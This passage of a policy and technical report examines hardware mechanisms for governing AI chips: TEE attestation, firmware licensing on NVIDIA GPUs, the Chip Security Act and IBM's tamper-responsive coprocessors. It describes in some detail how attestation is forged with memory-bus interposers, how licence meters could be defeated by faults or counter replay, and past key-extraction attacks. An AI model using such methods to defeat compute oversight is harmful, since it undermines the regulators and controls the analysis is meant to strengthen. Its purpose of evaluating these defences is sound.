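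The researchers extracted the key that underlies Intel's attestation from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully trusted and up to date. The key let them sign false reports for any machine. They then ran GPU workloads with no TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation, without having to break the GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's reports don't identify the virtual machine using the GPU, so an attacker can present a genuine report from a different GPU. A regulator that issued licences based on these reports could approve a machine whose software it had never checked.

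Intel gives every processor its own attestation key, so a thief who steals one can impersonate only that processor. But Keysight (2025) points out that a verifier can't tell whether a report came from the processor or from the thief. The thief could therefore use one stolen key to make a whole fleet of unprotected machines pass attestation.

A regulator with a register of chips could limit this by refusing to give one identity more licences than one machine could use. An owner hiding a fleet would then have to extract a key from each machine. This would raise the cost per device, but at these prices it would not deter a state.

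### What the memory encryption leaves out

These attacks don't break the encryption cipher. They exploit three protections that Intel and AMD left out to make TEEs work with more memory.

Randomness in the encryption makes the same data look different each time the processor writes it. Without it, writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted pattern. An eavesdropper can then build a dictionary of which patterns correspond to which values and use it to recognise secrets later. Intel's advisory *TEE.fail* (2025) describes WireTap and TEE.fail as attacks of this kind.

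Integrity means that the processor detects when someone has changed its data. The usual method is a keyed integrity tag, a short value that the processor calculates from the data, its address and a secret key. When the processor reads the data back, it recalculates the tag and checks that the two match. Unlike OpenTitan's check bits, the tag is secure against forgery. An attacker without the key would have to guess it, and a 64-bit tag has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values.

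Freshness means that the data is the latest version. A tag alone can't guarantee this, because an attacker can put back an old value together with its old tag, and the pair will still match. The remedy is to add a counter:

1. The processor keeps a counter for each block of memory and increases it with every write.
2. It includes the counter when it calculates the tag. Old data and an old tag no longer match the new counter.
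3. It also uses the counter in the encryption, so that the same data produces a different pattern each time. This supplies the missing randomness.
4. The counters take up too much space to stay on the chip, so the processor groups them and protects each group with another counter. It repeats this until a single counter, the root of the tree, covers everything.
5. The root stays inside the processor. If an attacker restores an old block with its old tag and counter, there will be a mismatch somewhere on the path to the root.

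Intel's original SGX protected against such replays, but *SecScale* (2024) reports that this protection was hard to extend beyond 256 megabytes. The server versions protect up to a terabyte. If every 64 bytes of data need an 8-byte tag and an 8-byte counter, a terabyte needs 128 gigabytes for each, plus space for the upper levels of the tree. If each counter covers eight below it, the tree has 8 levels for 256 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte. The processor can keep recently used levels on the chip, but in the worst case one read requires a dozen more. Chuang and colleagues say that combining this protection with large memories still needs more research.

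Accelerators may need fewer counters, because they usually read memory in large, continuous blocks. With one counter per megabyte, a terabyte of memory would need only 8 megabytes of counters, which could fit on the chip. Several designs in the NDSS survey use such large blocks for neural network chips. GPUs access memory less regularly, so designs for them mix large and small blocks.

The memory in AI accelerators is also harder to tap than the host's. High-bandwidth memory sits in stacks inside the accelerator's package, and Wang and colleagues consider the physical threat to it minimal. The memory modules of the host's main processor plug into sockets, where an interposer can fit. NVIDIA's GPUs have their own root of trust, but their confidential computing still needs a TEE in the host, whose memory an interposer can reach. This is a good reason for an enforcement design not to depend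 on the host's TEE. A guarantee processor that kept its keys and programs in on-chip memory would avoid the problem.

### The vendors' threat models

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by repeating that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope for their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company doesn't plan to provide mitigations. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* notes that both companies had also called WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope. The exclusion also affects NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on an Intel or AMD processor to anchor its trust.

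This exclusion makes sense if the customer trusts the cloud company's guards and technicians and mainly fears hackers. But the companies also advertise protection from people inside the data centre. In *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, an article for Intel, Valamehr (2026) writes that confidential computing aims to protect sensitive workloads even against "malicious insiders". In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat these systems are supposed to withstand.

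The objection is even stronger for an enforcement co-processor, because the most likely attacker owns the building that houses it. Chuang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in blockchain networks, which let anyone join from anywhere if their hardware passes attestation. Some of these networks now check that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only listed processors. Both remedies work only if someone trustworthy guards the machines. A treaty inspector could also keep a list of accepted processors, but would still need seals around the motherboard because the owner controls access between visits.

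Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update, which changes some of a processor's internal instructions, can't alter the memory encryption circuit in existing processors. A full repair will therefore require new hardware.

### What changed in 2026

The newest attacks suggest that partial repairs would not be enough. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used an interposer to make the processor read old data as if it were current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5. The device runs at full memory speed and takes only minutes to install. The attacker can then do everything else from software.

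TDX has two memory integrity settings, which Intel (2026) calls logical and cryptographic. The cryptographic setting adds keyed tags. It would have stopped DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but not from forging the attestation of a virtual machine that the attacker had launched. Tampering is the obvious danger for a cloud customer, but forged attestation is worse for a regulator, because an owner who breaks the rules wants to send a false report about its own work.

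The cost per device would be low. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight in each server, would need 12,500 interposers, one per server. At the researchers' prices, the parts would cost about $2 million. If each interposer took ten minutes to install, a hundred technicians could finish in under three working days. Testing and failed installations would add to the cost, but the total would have to be many times higher to matter to a state or a large AI company.

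*Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, in which a malicious hypervisor can read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. An owner who controls the hypervisor could repeat the attack across a fleet at almost no cost per device. Guards and seals would not prevent this, but a software update may be able to.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a study in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data by watching how a protected virtual machine used shared parts of the processor. Intel says developers can prevent this by following its guidance on side channels. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a client relying on attestation from the genuine server to a compromised machine, because the protocol checks the software but not which machine the client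 is talking to. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. A regulator should therefore encrypt each licence for one registered accelerator, so that no other machine can use it.

Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection into its Versal chips against attacks through the back of the silicon. This could help against lasers and probes like those in the RP2350 contest, but it doesn't secure a server's memory bus.

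### Which settings a TEE suits

TEEs are best suited to protecting model weights, because the owner wants the TEE to work and can guard the building. A TEE protects the weights from hackers who take over the host's software, provided the owner fixes flaws like the one behind *Mior*. It is weaker against a rogue technician, who might need only a few minutes with a server. An AI company should therefore combine it with locked racks and checks on staff, and hesitate to send its most valuable weights to a data centre it doesn't control.

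In domestic oversight, TEEs can provide useful evidence at low cost, since many companies will already have the hardware. Whistleblowers could expose a company that cheats, and auditors could compare its attested jobs with its chip register and electricity use. These outside checks are essential because a small group could forge the attestation reports with cheap equipment.

Today's products are poorly suited to treaty verification. The state being inspected has physical access to the chips, skilled engineers and a motive to forge attestation reports, and it may have no reason to trust the American companies that certify the keys. A later design might be good enough if it did not rely on the host's TEE, gave inspectors control of the certificates and kept the hardware sealed between visits.

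A TEE on its own is unsuitable for treaty enforcement, because a state that has renounced the treaty can turn off confidential mode and keep training without having to forge anything.

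## Firmware on the accelerator's own processors

The owner of an NVIDIA GPU can turn off confidential computing but can't run the chip without its firmware. Much of that firmware runs on small management processors that NVIDIA already builds into its GPUs. A usage rule placed there would need no new silicon and could reach chips as a software update. James Petrie, who later co-wrote the flexHEG papers, published a design for such a rule in 2024. NVIDIA had tried its own usage rule in 2021, using firmware and drivers to limit cryptocurrency mining.

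### The processors NVIDIA already ships

A typical NVIDIA chipset contains 10 to 40 cores based on RISC-V, an open processor standard, according to the industry body behind it (RISC-V, 2025). NVIDIA shipped more than a billion of these cores in 2024. Some control memory, video or the links to other chips, while others manage power and security.

The most powerful of these processors is the GPU System Processor (GSP), which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* traces to the Turing generation of GPUs. The driver on the host computer sends the GSP a general command, and the GSP translates it into settings for the GPU's control registers. The GSP has full access to the GPU, including the memory controllers.

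These processors could support all three example rules for an enforcement co-processor. Firmware on the GSP could prevent work from starting without a licence, the power-management firmware could slow the chip, and the firmware that controls the links could block connections outside a permitted cluster. But a small management core is far too slow to recheck a sample of the accelerator's calculations, so it is better suited to counting and stopping work than to finding out what the work was.

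The GSP's reach is also a risk, because a flaw in its firmware could expose the whole GPU. NVIDIA limits this risk with a separation kernel, a small program that divides a core's software into isolated partitions. Engineers can verify each partition separately, so a licence checker could run in its own partition, away from more complicated code.

NVIDIA signs its firmware and has written some of the security-critical parts in SPARK, a programming language designed for proving mathematically how code behaves. In C, which is more common, a routine that copies a licence file without checking its length might overwrite neighbouring memory, which an attacker could use to take control. SPARK's tools report a problem unless they can prove that the copy always fits. Engineers can also add their own rules, such as "the allowance increases only after a successful signature check", and try to prove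 that the program obeys them for every possible input.

Such a proof covers only the properties someone thought to state, as the Starbleed flaw in Xilinx's FPGAs showed. It also holds only if the processor executes every instruction correctly, which a voltage glitch can prevent.

### How an offline licence works

Offline licensing means that a chip stops working unless it receives a signed licence, which the owner can deliver without connecting the chip to the internet. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out the simplest version he could. Each licence contains a device number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

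1. It looks in its memory for a licence with its own device number, a licence number higher than any it has used, a reasonable allowance and a valid signature from the regulator.
2. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It reduces the meter as it runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

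Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 GHz. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track the time a chip spends running, but they can't be used to tell what work the chip is doing. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so one licence covers at most about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need at least 170,000 licences, as would thousands of small jobs with the same total.

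The licence also has no expiry date, so an owner could save licences and keep running its chips after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more only after an attestation report shows that the chip has used its old ones. Some reserve is useful, because otherwise a late delivery could interrupt a training run. But if each chip held four weekly licences, a regulator would have to wait about a month to stop a cluster.

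Recording used licences securely is difficult. If the record is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can restore an old copy and use the same licence again. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, tiny on-chip fuses that can change only once, but estimates that only tens or hundreds may be free. The simplest counter burns one fuse per licence, so 100 fuses would allow one licence every 18 days over a five-year lifetime. The chip also loses any unused allowance when turned off, so each restart would require a new licence and burn another fuse. If it restarted once a week, it would run out of fuses in less than two years.

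Petrie's alternative needs no permanent record. At each start, the chip generates a request containing a random number for the regulator to sign. The random number prevents old replies from being reused, as in attestation. This would also make stockpiling harder, but the regulator would have to answer promptly at every restart, and a halt in approvals would soon affect everyone, including owners who had done nothing wrong.

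### What the licensing designs reuse

Petrie built on two reports from January 2024. One was *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues. It considered offline licensing and a "fixed set", one form of the limit on cluster size. The aim was to let companies export chips that American rules would otherwise restrict, which would give chip makers a commercial reason to adopt the mechanism.

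RAND's version of offline licensing depends heavily on the meter. Petrie explains that Kulp and colleagues proposed taking several measurements and checking that they agree, because someone might tamper with the wires that carry the meter's readings. The check assumes that falsifying all the measurements consistently is much harder than falsifying one. A mismatch must also carry a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance, or the attacker can keep trying.

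Petrie's version reuses more of what is already on the chip:

| Existing part | Its job in the licensing design | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Stops the owner from loading firmware without the licence check | The maker's signing key is secret and no signed release has a serious flaw |
| Rollback counter | Blocks older firmware | Someone has advanced the counter on every chip |
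| Protected memory | Records used licences | It has free space and the owner can't rewrite it |
| Device number | Ties a licence to one chip | The owner can't copy or change it |
| Clock | Measures use | The owner can't slow or stop the count unnoticed |
| Attestation | Shows the regulator the firmware version and the licences used | The report includes both |

He inferred from NVIDIA's product brief that the H100 has the essential features. The brief says that a security controller checks the GPU's firmware before start-up and provides rollback protection, which requires some protected memory. It doesn't say how much of that memory is free.

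Multiparty approval of licences would not protect against misuse of the chip maker's signing key. Petrie suggests that each licence could require signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. But the regulators' public keys are inside the firmware, and the chip maker alone signs the firmware. Anyone who obtained the maker's key could replace the regulators' keys or remove the licence check. The arrangement is therefore no safer than the chip maker's signing process, which could fail through theft, a dishonest employee or a mistake.

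### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because cryptocurrency miners wanted the same cards to earn Ethereum. NVIDIA responded by making some gaming cards detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, and it sold separate processors to miners. NVIDIA said that the driver, the chip and its firmware authenticated one another so that nobody could remove the limit by changing just one of them.

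| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | NVIDIA releases the GeForce RTX 3060 with the limit |
| March 2021 | NVIDIA publishes a test driver that removes the limit in some configurations, then withdraws it |
| May 2021 | NVIDIA introduces revised RTX 3060 cards that need a newer driver, and extends the limit to other models |
| August 2021 | A mining program reaches about 70% of full speed on limited cards |
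| February–March 2022 | Hackers steal data from NVIDIA, demand the removal of the limit and leak code-signing certificates |
| May 2022 | NiceHash, a mining company, releases software that restores full speed |
| September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining |
| October 2022 | A new NVIDIA driver no longer applies the limit |

NVIDIA caused the first failure less than three weeks after the card went on sale, by releasing a test driver that contained code meant for internal development. Withdrawing the driver did not remove the copies that people had already downloaded, so NVIDIA had to change the cards it sold next. This is an example of a danger that Petrie describes in general terms. If a vendor signs one faulty release, anyone whose chip still accepts that version can keep using it. A rollback counter helps only if someone advances it after the mistake, and an owner who prefers the faulty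 version has no reason to do so.

The leaked certificates were for signing Windows software, not the GPUs' firmware, but other attackers used them to make malware look legitimate. The theft shows how much a licensing scheme would depend on the security of the vendor that holds the keys, since a break-in there could affect every chip at once.

None of the events in the table required attacking a chip with a laser or forging a firmware signature, so distribution and key handling matter as much as the circuits.

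The eventual loss of the limit is weaker evidence against licensing. The limiter had to recognise one type of computation, and developers could change mining programs until it no longer recognised them. Petrie points out that a licence is simpler because it doesn't need to distinguish between workloads. The mining case is a closer precedent for rules that do need to, such as a ban on large training runs that still allows other work.

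The incentives were also different. NVIDIA wanted to steer miners towards another product and faced no legal penalty if the limit failed. A company under a legal duty might test its releases more carefully and fix flaws faster. But a state evading limits on AI would have far more money and expertise than the miners, who were after modest profits on each card.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

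In the summer of 2025, American officials were considering location trackers for exported chips. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that Beijing had just summoned NVIDIA to discuss tracking and other alleged security risks in its H20 chip. NVIDIA responded to both governments with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which Reber wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors.

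Reber mainly argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, so the harm could be serious. He rejects the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature.

He also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the American government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to recover its keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, the best known of which let users keep the encryption while avoiding the government's access. The case is a warning about poor design, and it is especially relevant to regulators because the chip's own users defeated the control.

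The argument is strongest against a secret mechanism that someone can trigger remotely. An offline licensing scheme could be public and would need no remote connection to the chip. It would still let an outside authority stop a machine against its owner's wishes, and someone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences to anyone. A technical failure at the regulator could also idle thousands of chips. Restricting the rule to data-centre GPUs would exempt most of the scanners and cars on Reber's list, but not the scientific and medical work that runs in data centres.

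NVIDIA's own history somewhat weakens its position. The mining limiter was public and only slowed one activity, so it was much milder than a kill switch. But it was not an optional feature under the user's control, because customers could not turn it off.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The bill is about where chips go, and the version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware. Rehman notes that the government would have up to a year after enactment to require these mechanisms, using techniques already feasible at enactment. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill leaves more invasive measures, such as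 slowing a chip down, to a later study.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, the association also argued that rushing to require unproven features would damage trust in American chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that NVIDIA itself has called software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100s. It adds that companies can't demand proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it.

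NVIDIA announced its own location software in December 2025. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes it as optional software that uses the GPU's confidential-computing features. The software estimates location from network delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 2 milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it look closer without getting a nearer machine to answer for it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

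The weak point is the key that signs the answer. If an owner extracted it, a computer in Malaysia could answer for a GPU in China. CSIS complains that the bill does not say how to verify location if someone compromises the trusted execution environment, or what happens to owners who send false signals.

Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, says the industry's public doubts do not match what NVIDIA has told him. In an MIT Technology Review interview published on 12 November 2026, he said NVIDIA's representatives responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the interview and notes that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking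 Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) adds that Foster did not ask why NVIDIA wasn't already using such tools voluntarily.

Foster's account is plausible but comes from one politician, who is promoting a bill. It also concerns location tracking, which is easier than making a chip enforce rules against its owner. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign cloud companies is better evidence that tracking is feasible. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company announced the requirement on 30 November to help combat smuggling but gave no start date. A tool that works with cooperative customers may also fail against smugglers, who can decline to install it.

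NVIDIA's view of chip smuggling has changed too. In October, the company told MIT Technology Review that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of its products. On 3 December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

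The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but on 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed and that they expected to release the text within days. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety campaign group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

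Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a valid licence before an advanced GPU could connect. That requirement would be much closer to Petrie's design than anything in the current bill.

### How well firmware would do the job

Firmware's main advantage is that it could be deployed soon. Petrie guessed in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that deployment could begin within a year, though he acknowledged that the details of the chips were not public. His later estimates with Aarne, for a more ambitious device, are longer, but a firmware update would still generally be ready sooner than a processor built into new accelerators.

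New GPUs could leave the factory with the licence check installed and the rollback counter already advanced, but the update would reach older chips more slowly because their owners would have to install it themselves. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Smugglers have given up both, so the chips they already have would probably keep working without licences. The update would mostly affect companies that intend to obey the law and anyone who smuggles newer chips.

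Firmware can read counters, control power and refuse to start jobs without sending any of those signals across a circuit board. This gives it better access to the chip's internal state than a plug-in card has. It is not an interlock, however, because most data can flow between memory and the compute units without passing through the management cores. This limitation matters little for Petrie's rule, since a licence needs only a reliable count and a way to halt the chip, but much more for a rule about what someone is training.

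The firmware is hard to audit at present. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux kernel driver but distributes the GSP's firmware as a signed binary file. A domestic regulator could inspect the firmware's source code confidentially, compile its own copy and compare the hash with the one in a GPU's attestation report. It would also have to examine the firmware on other cores that could interfere with the licence check. A rival government would need the same access, and would still have to trust circuits it could not see and the American company that made them, which could sign replacement firmware at any time.

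Petrie concedes that firmware alone is vulnerable to physical attack, but expects that attackers would need expensive equipment and would struggle to repeat the attack reliably on thousands of chips. The expectation about equipment looks optimistic, since some entrants in the RP2350 contest used less than $1,000 of equipment to defeat a chip designed to resist glitches. Nobody in the contest attacked anything as large as a GPU, so Petrie may still be right that the attack would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

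How often an attacker would have to repeat the fault depends on how the firmware is programmed. A fault that made the chip accept one false licence would let it run for about a week. If the meter were a 64-bit number and the fault set it to its maximum value, the chip could run for more than 300 years, as long as no one turned it off. The firmware should therefore reject any meter reading larger than a single licence could produce, and keep a second copy of the meter for comparison.

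These protections may be enough to justify early deployment for domestic oversight and export controls, because most large companies would risk more than they would gain by tampering. But a state that had renounced a treaty could refuse further updates and run its chips on saved licences while it developed an attack on the licence check.

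## IBM's cryptographic coprocessors and the tamper-responsive enclosure

IBM's cryptographic coprocessors are small programmable computers on plug-in cards. Unlike GPU firmware, which has no physical barrier around it, they are sealed in an enclosure that erases the card's secrets when it detects an intrusion. The IBM 4758 went on sale in August 1997, mainly to banks. These cards are the closest precedent yet built for an enforcement co-processor, because IBM designed them for places where the person holding the card may be the attacker. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (2001) traces the work to Abyss, a 1980s project to prevent software piracy, so the product line began as a way to enforce rules on a computer's owner.

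### How the enclosure detects an intrusion

*Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999), a paper by the 4758's designers, describes how IBM wraps the circuits in several layers of flexible sheet, each with a grid of conductors, and embeds the package in resin. A circuit monitors the conductors for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity. The conductors are not metal and closely resemble the resin, so an attacker has trouble finding them or removing the resin without damaging them. A thin cable runs out through the folds, because an ordinary connector would leave a hole.

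The card stores secrets in memory that loses its contents without power, and a battery supplies that power when the card is unplugged. When the card's tamper-detection circuit senses an intrusion, it connects the memory's power line to ground, which erases the secrets almost immediately. This works even if the main processor is off or under the attacker's control.

An attacker might try to stop the memory from losing its contents. This kind of memory can retain data when it is very cold or after exposure to ionising radiation, so the card erases the memory if it senses either. A value stored for years can also leave an imprint, which the software prevents by regularly inverting the bits. Other circuits guard against abnormal voltages and clock signals. Smith and Weingart concede that no provably tamper-proof system exists.

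### Software from parties who distrust one another

The enclosure is of little use if malicious software on the card can read the keys. Smith and Weingart assumed that any rewritable software might behave arbitrarily badly. They therefore added a separate microcontroller that restricts access to memory according to a trust level, which starts at 0 and can only go up:

1. A reset starts the processor from permanent memory at level 0, with access to every secret.
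2. This permanent code checks the next layer, which handles updates, and raises the level to 1.
3. The update layer checks the operating system and the application, installs any properly signed update, and raises the level to 2.
4. The operating system starts, and can raise the level again before it runs the application.

Each increase in level blocks access to the previous layer's secrets, and only resetting the whole card returns the level to 0. From level 2 onwards, no software can rewrite the stored programs, a protection that Cisco's Trust Anchor lacked.

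A different organisation can control each layer and sign its updates. Each organisation can also choose in advance to accept updates to the layers below its own always, never, or only when it has signed them. An update that an organisation hasn't accepted can still go ahead, but the card then erases that organisation's secrets.

Under a treaty, governments could control the rule-checking layer while the manufacturer controlled the layers below. If the manufacturer replaced the software in those lower layers without the governments' approval, the rule checker would lose its keys and could no longer sign reports. Petrie's licensing firmware lacks this protection. Losing the keys would restrain the accelerator only if the accelerator needed signed permission to run.

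Attestation relies on the same protections. Each card creates its own key pair inside the enclosure at the factory, and IBM certifies the public key. When someone updates the layer that holds the private key, the card creates a new pair, signs a certificate for it with the old key, and deletes the old key. The certificate lists the software versions involved, so an outsider can reject reports from a card whose key was once exposed to a flawed version. A buyer who distrusts IBM can open and examine a sample of cards, then have the others generate new keys after delivery.

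### What FIPS 140 Level 4 covers

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. In November 1998 the 4758 became the first device to reach Level 4, the highest. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) describes what this required. An independent laboratory tried as many physical attacks as it could. IBM also had to model the card's internal software mathematically and prove that it preserved certain security properties. The paperwork came to almost 1,000 pages.

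The rule that the card must detect any penetration proved impractical to test, so IBM, the laboratory and the government instead agreed on a specification based on the best penetration technology of the time. A Level 4 rating is therefore good evidence that a card resists the attacks a commercial laboratory can attempt, but weaker evidence that it resists a state with better tools or several years to prepare.

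Smith and colleagues also identified gaps in the standard. It had no rules for resisting software attacks and was unclear about power analysis, a side-channel attack. It also didn't cover how the people who control a device protect their own signing keys, or how a recipient can tell a genuine device from one altered in transit.

NIST's *Certificate #4558* gives IBM's latest card, the 4770, an overall Level 4 rating under FIPS 140-2, with an end date of 21 September 2026. It marks "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable, so the rating provides no assurance in that category.

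A certificate also applies only to particular software. Cryptsoft reproduces a Level 4 certificate from 2000 that covers a 4758's hardware and its two start-up layers. It also lists a certificate that covers another 4758 model with its operating system, rated Level 3 overall but Level 4 for physical security. Neither certificate covers the banking application.

Tying certificates to particular software is awkward for flexHEG because its rules are meant to change. Evaluators could certify the enclosure and start-up code once, but they would need a faster way to review each new set of rules.

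### How researchers extracted a key in 2001

Clayton and Bond (2001), in *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, showed that a person could obtain the card's secret keys with the enclosure intact. The card ran IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the software that banks used for cash machines. CCA was supposed to prevent anyone from extracting a key without the right permissions and several accomplices, but the researchers made it export all its keys for the DES and 3DES ciphers. They needed about 20 minutes of access, according to their summary, which aleph1 (2001) posted to the Bugtraq security mailing list.

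Clayton and Bond (2003) combined several flaws in CCA and tested the attack in a simulated banking environment. They targeted a key that a bank can use to calculate its customers' PINs. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* notes that cards running other software were not vulnerable.

Petrie and Aarne note that nobody has publicly broken the current Level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines, but that attackers did break an older IBM card. Those attackers never touched the mesh, so the break is not evidence of how strong the mesh is.

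The case is a warning about rule-checking software, because commands that are safe individually may be dangerous together. An enforcement co-processor has to accept licences, updates, declarations of work and requests for reports, and its owner can send these in any order, as often as they like. For example, if one command saves the operation count before a shutdown and another restores it afterwards, an owner who could restore an old count repeatedly would never reach a compute cap.

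Designers should therefore keep the command set small and try to prove properties of whole sequences, such as "no series of commands can lower the count". An owner could exploit a flaw of this kind across a whole fleet without opening any enclosure.

### Getting the heat out

The IBM 4769, the 4770's predecessor, draws at most about 23 watts, according to IBM. NVIDIA's H100 draws 700 watts and its B200 up to 1,200. An enclosure for one of these accelerators would therefore have to let out 30 to 50 times as much heat.

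Petrie and colleagues estimated whether heat could escape through a solid copper wall. The temperature difference across the wall is

Δ*T* = *qL*/*k*,

where *q* is the heat flow per square metre, *L* is the thickness and *k* is the thermal conductivity. An H100 produces 700 watts from a die of 820 mm², or about 854,000 watts per square metre. With 2 cm of copper, whose conductivity is 401 watts per metre per degree, the difference is about 42 °C. If the outside of the wall were at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 62 °C, which is acceptable for a GPU.

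The B200 does slightly better despite its higher power, because it spreads the heat over two large dies. If their combined area is 1,600 mm², the temperature difference is about 37 °C. A future chip that produced 2,000 watts from the same area would need a difference of 62 °C.

Copper alone can't detect an intrusion, however, and the materials that can are much poorer conductors of heat. Assuming a conductivity of 1 watt per metre per degree, a 0.1 mm layer of sensing mesh and resin directly above an H100 would add another 85 °C. If copper first spread the heat evenly over ten times the area, the layer would add about 9 °C. A thin mesh might therefore work on the outside of a large heat spreader, but not directly on the chip.

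The alternative is to carry the heat out in a fluid. Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure, which passes its heat to a second loop at the boundary. For air cooling, they suggest a wall of metallised foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe. Radio sensors inside would detect changes to the foam's shape, though the prototype Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only with metallic probes.

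The 4769's storage limit is 60 °C, and the 1999 design treats temperatures above the storage limit as tampering. An accelerator that routinely ran hotter would also need sensors with a higher temperature threshold, which would give an attacker more room to manipulate the temperature undetected.

### Repairs in a sealed enclosure

A bank can replace a failed card, but an AI cluster has far more parts, and they fail often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or between eight and nine times a day. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day.

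Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. That is at most about 360 incidents, a rate of 15% of the accelerators per year if each incident affected a different one. The share that would require opening an enclosure is probably much lower, because some faults are in cables or other equipment outside it.

If each accelerator has its own enclosure, the operator can swap the whole unit when something inside fails, as Petrie and colleagues point out. But if nobody may open the enclosure, the operator loses the accelerator even when the fault is in a cheap part. If 5% of accelerators needed a repair inside the enclosure each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose 5,000 a year, worth $150 million at $30,000 each.

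An enclosure that seals a whole rack of 72 accelerators is easier to design but harder to maintain. At the same failure rate, the rack would have a 2.5% chance of getting through a year without a fault, and about 13 of its accelerators would have failed after four years. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators. Adding spares is simpler in NVIDIA's racks, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in the grids of Google's TPU accelerators, where one failure disrupts the routes between others.

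If inspectors allow repairs instead, they have to make sure that nobody uses a repair visit as cover for tampering.

### Three kinds of enclosure

A device can also use its enclosure as a physically unclonable function (PUF). It measures tiny irregularities in the enclosure's wall, such as variations in the electrical properties of an embedded mesh, and calculates a secret key from them. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key.

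| Enclosure | Effect of an intrusion | Needs a battery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Leaves a mark for an inspector to find | Probably not | A skilled attacker may hide the mark |
| Tamper-responsive | Triggers erasure or disablement at once | Yes | False alarms can destroy working hardware |
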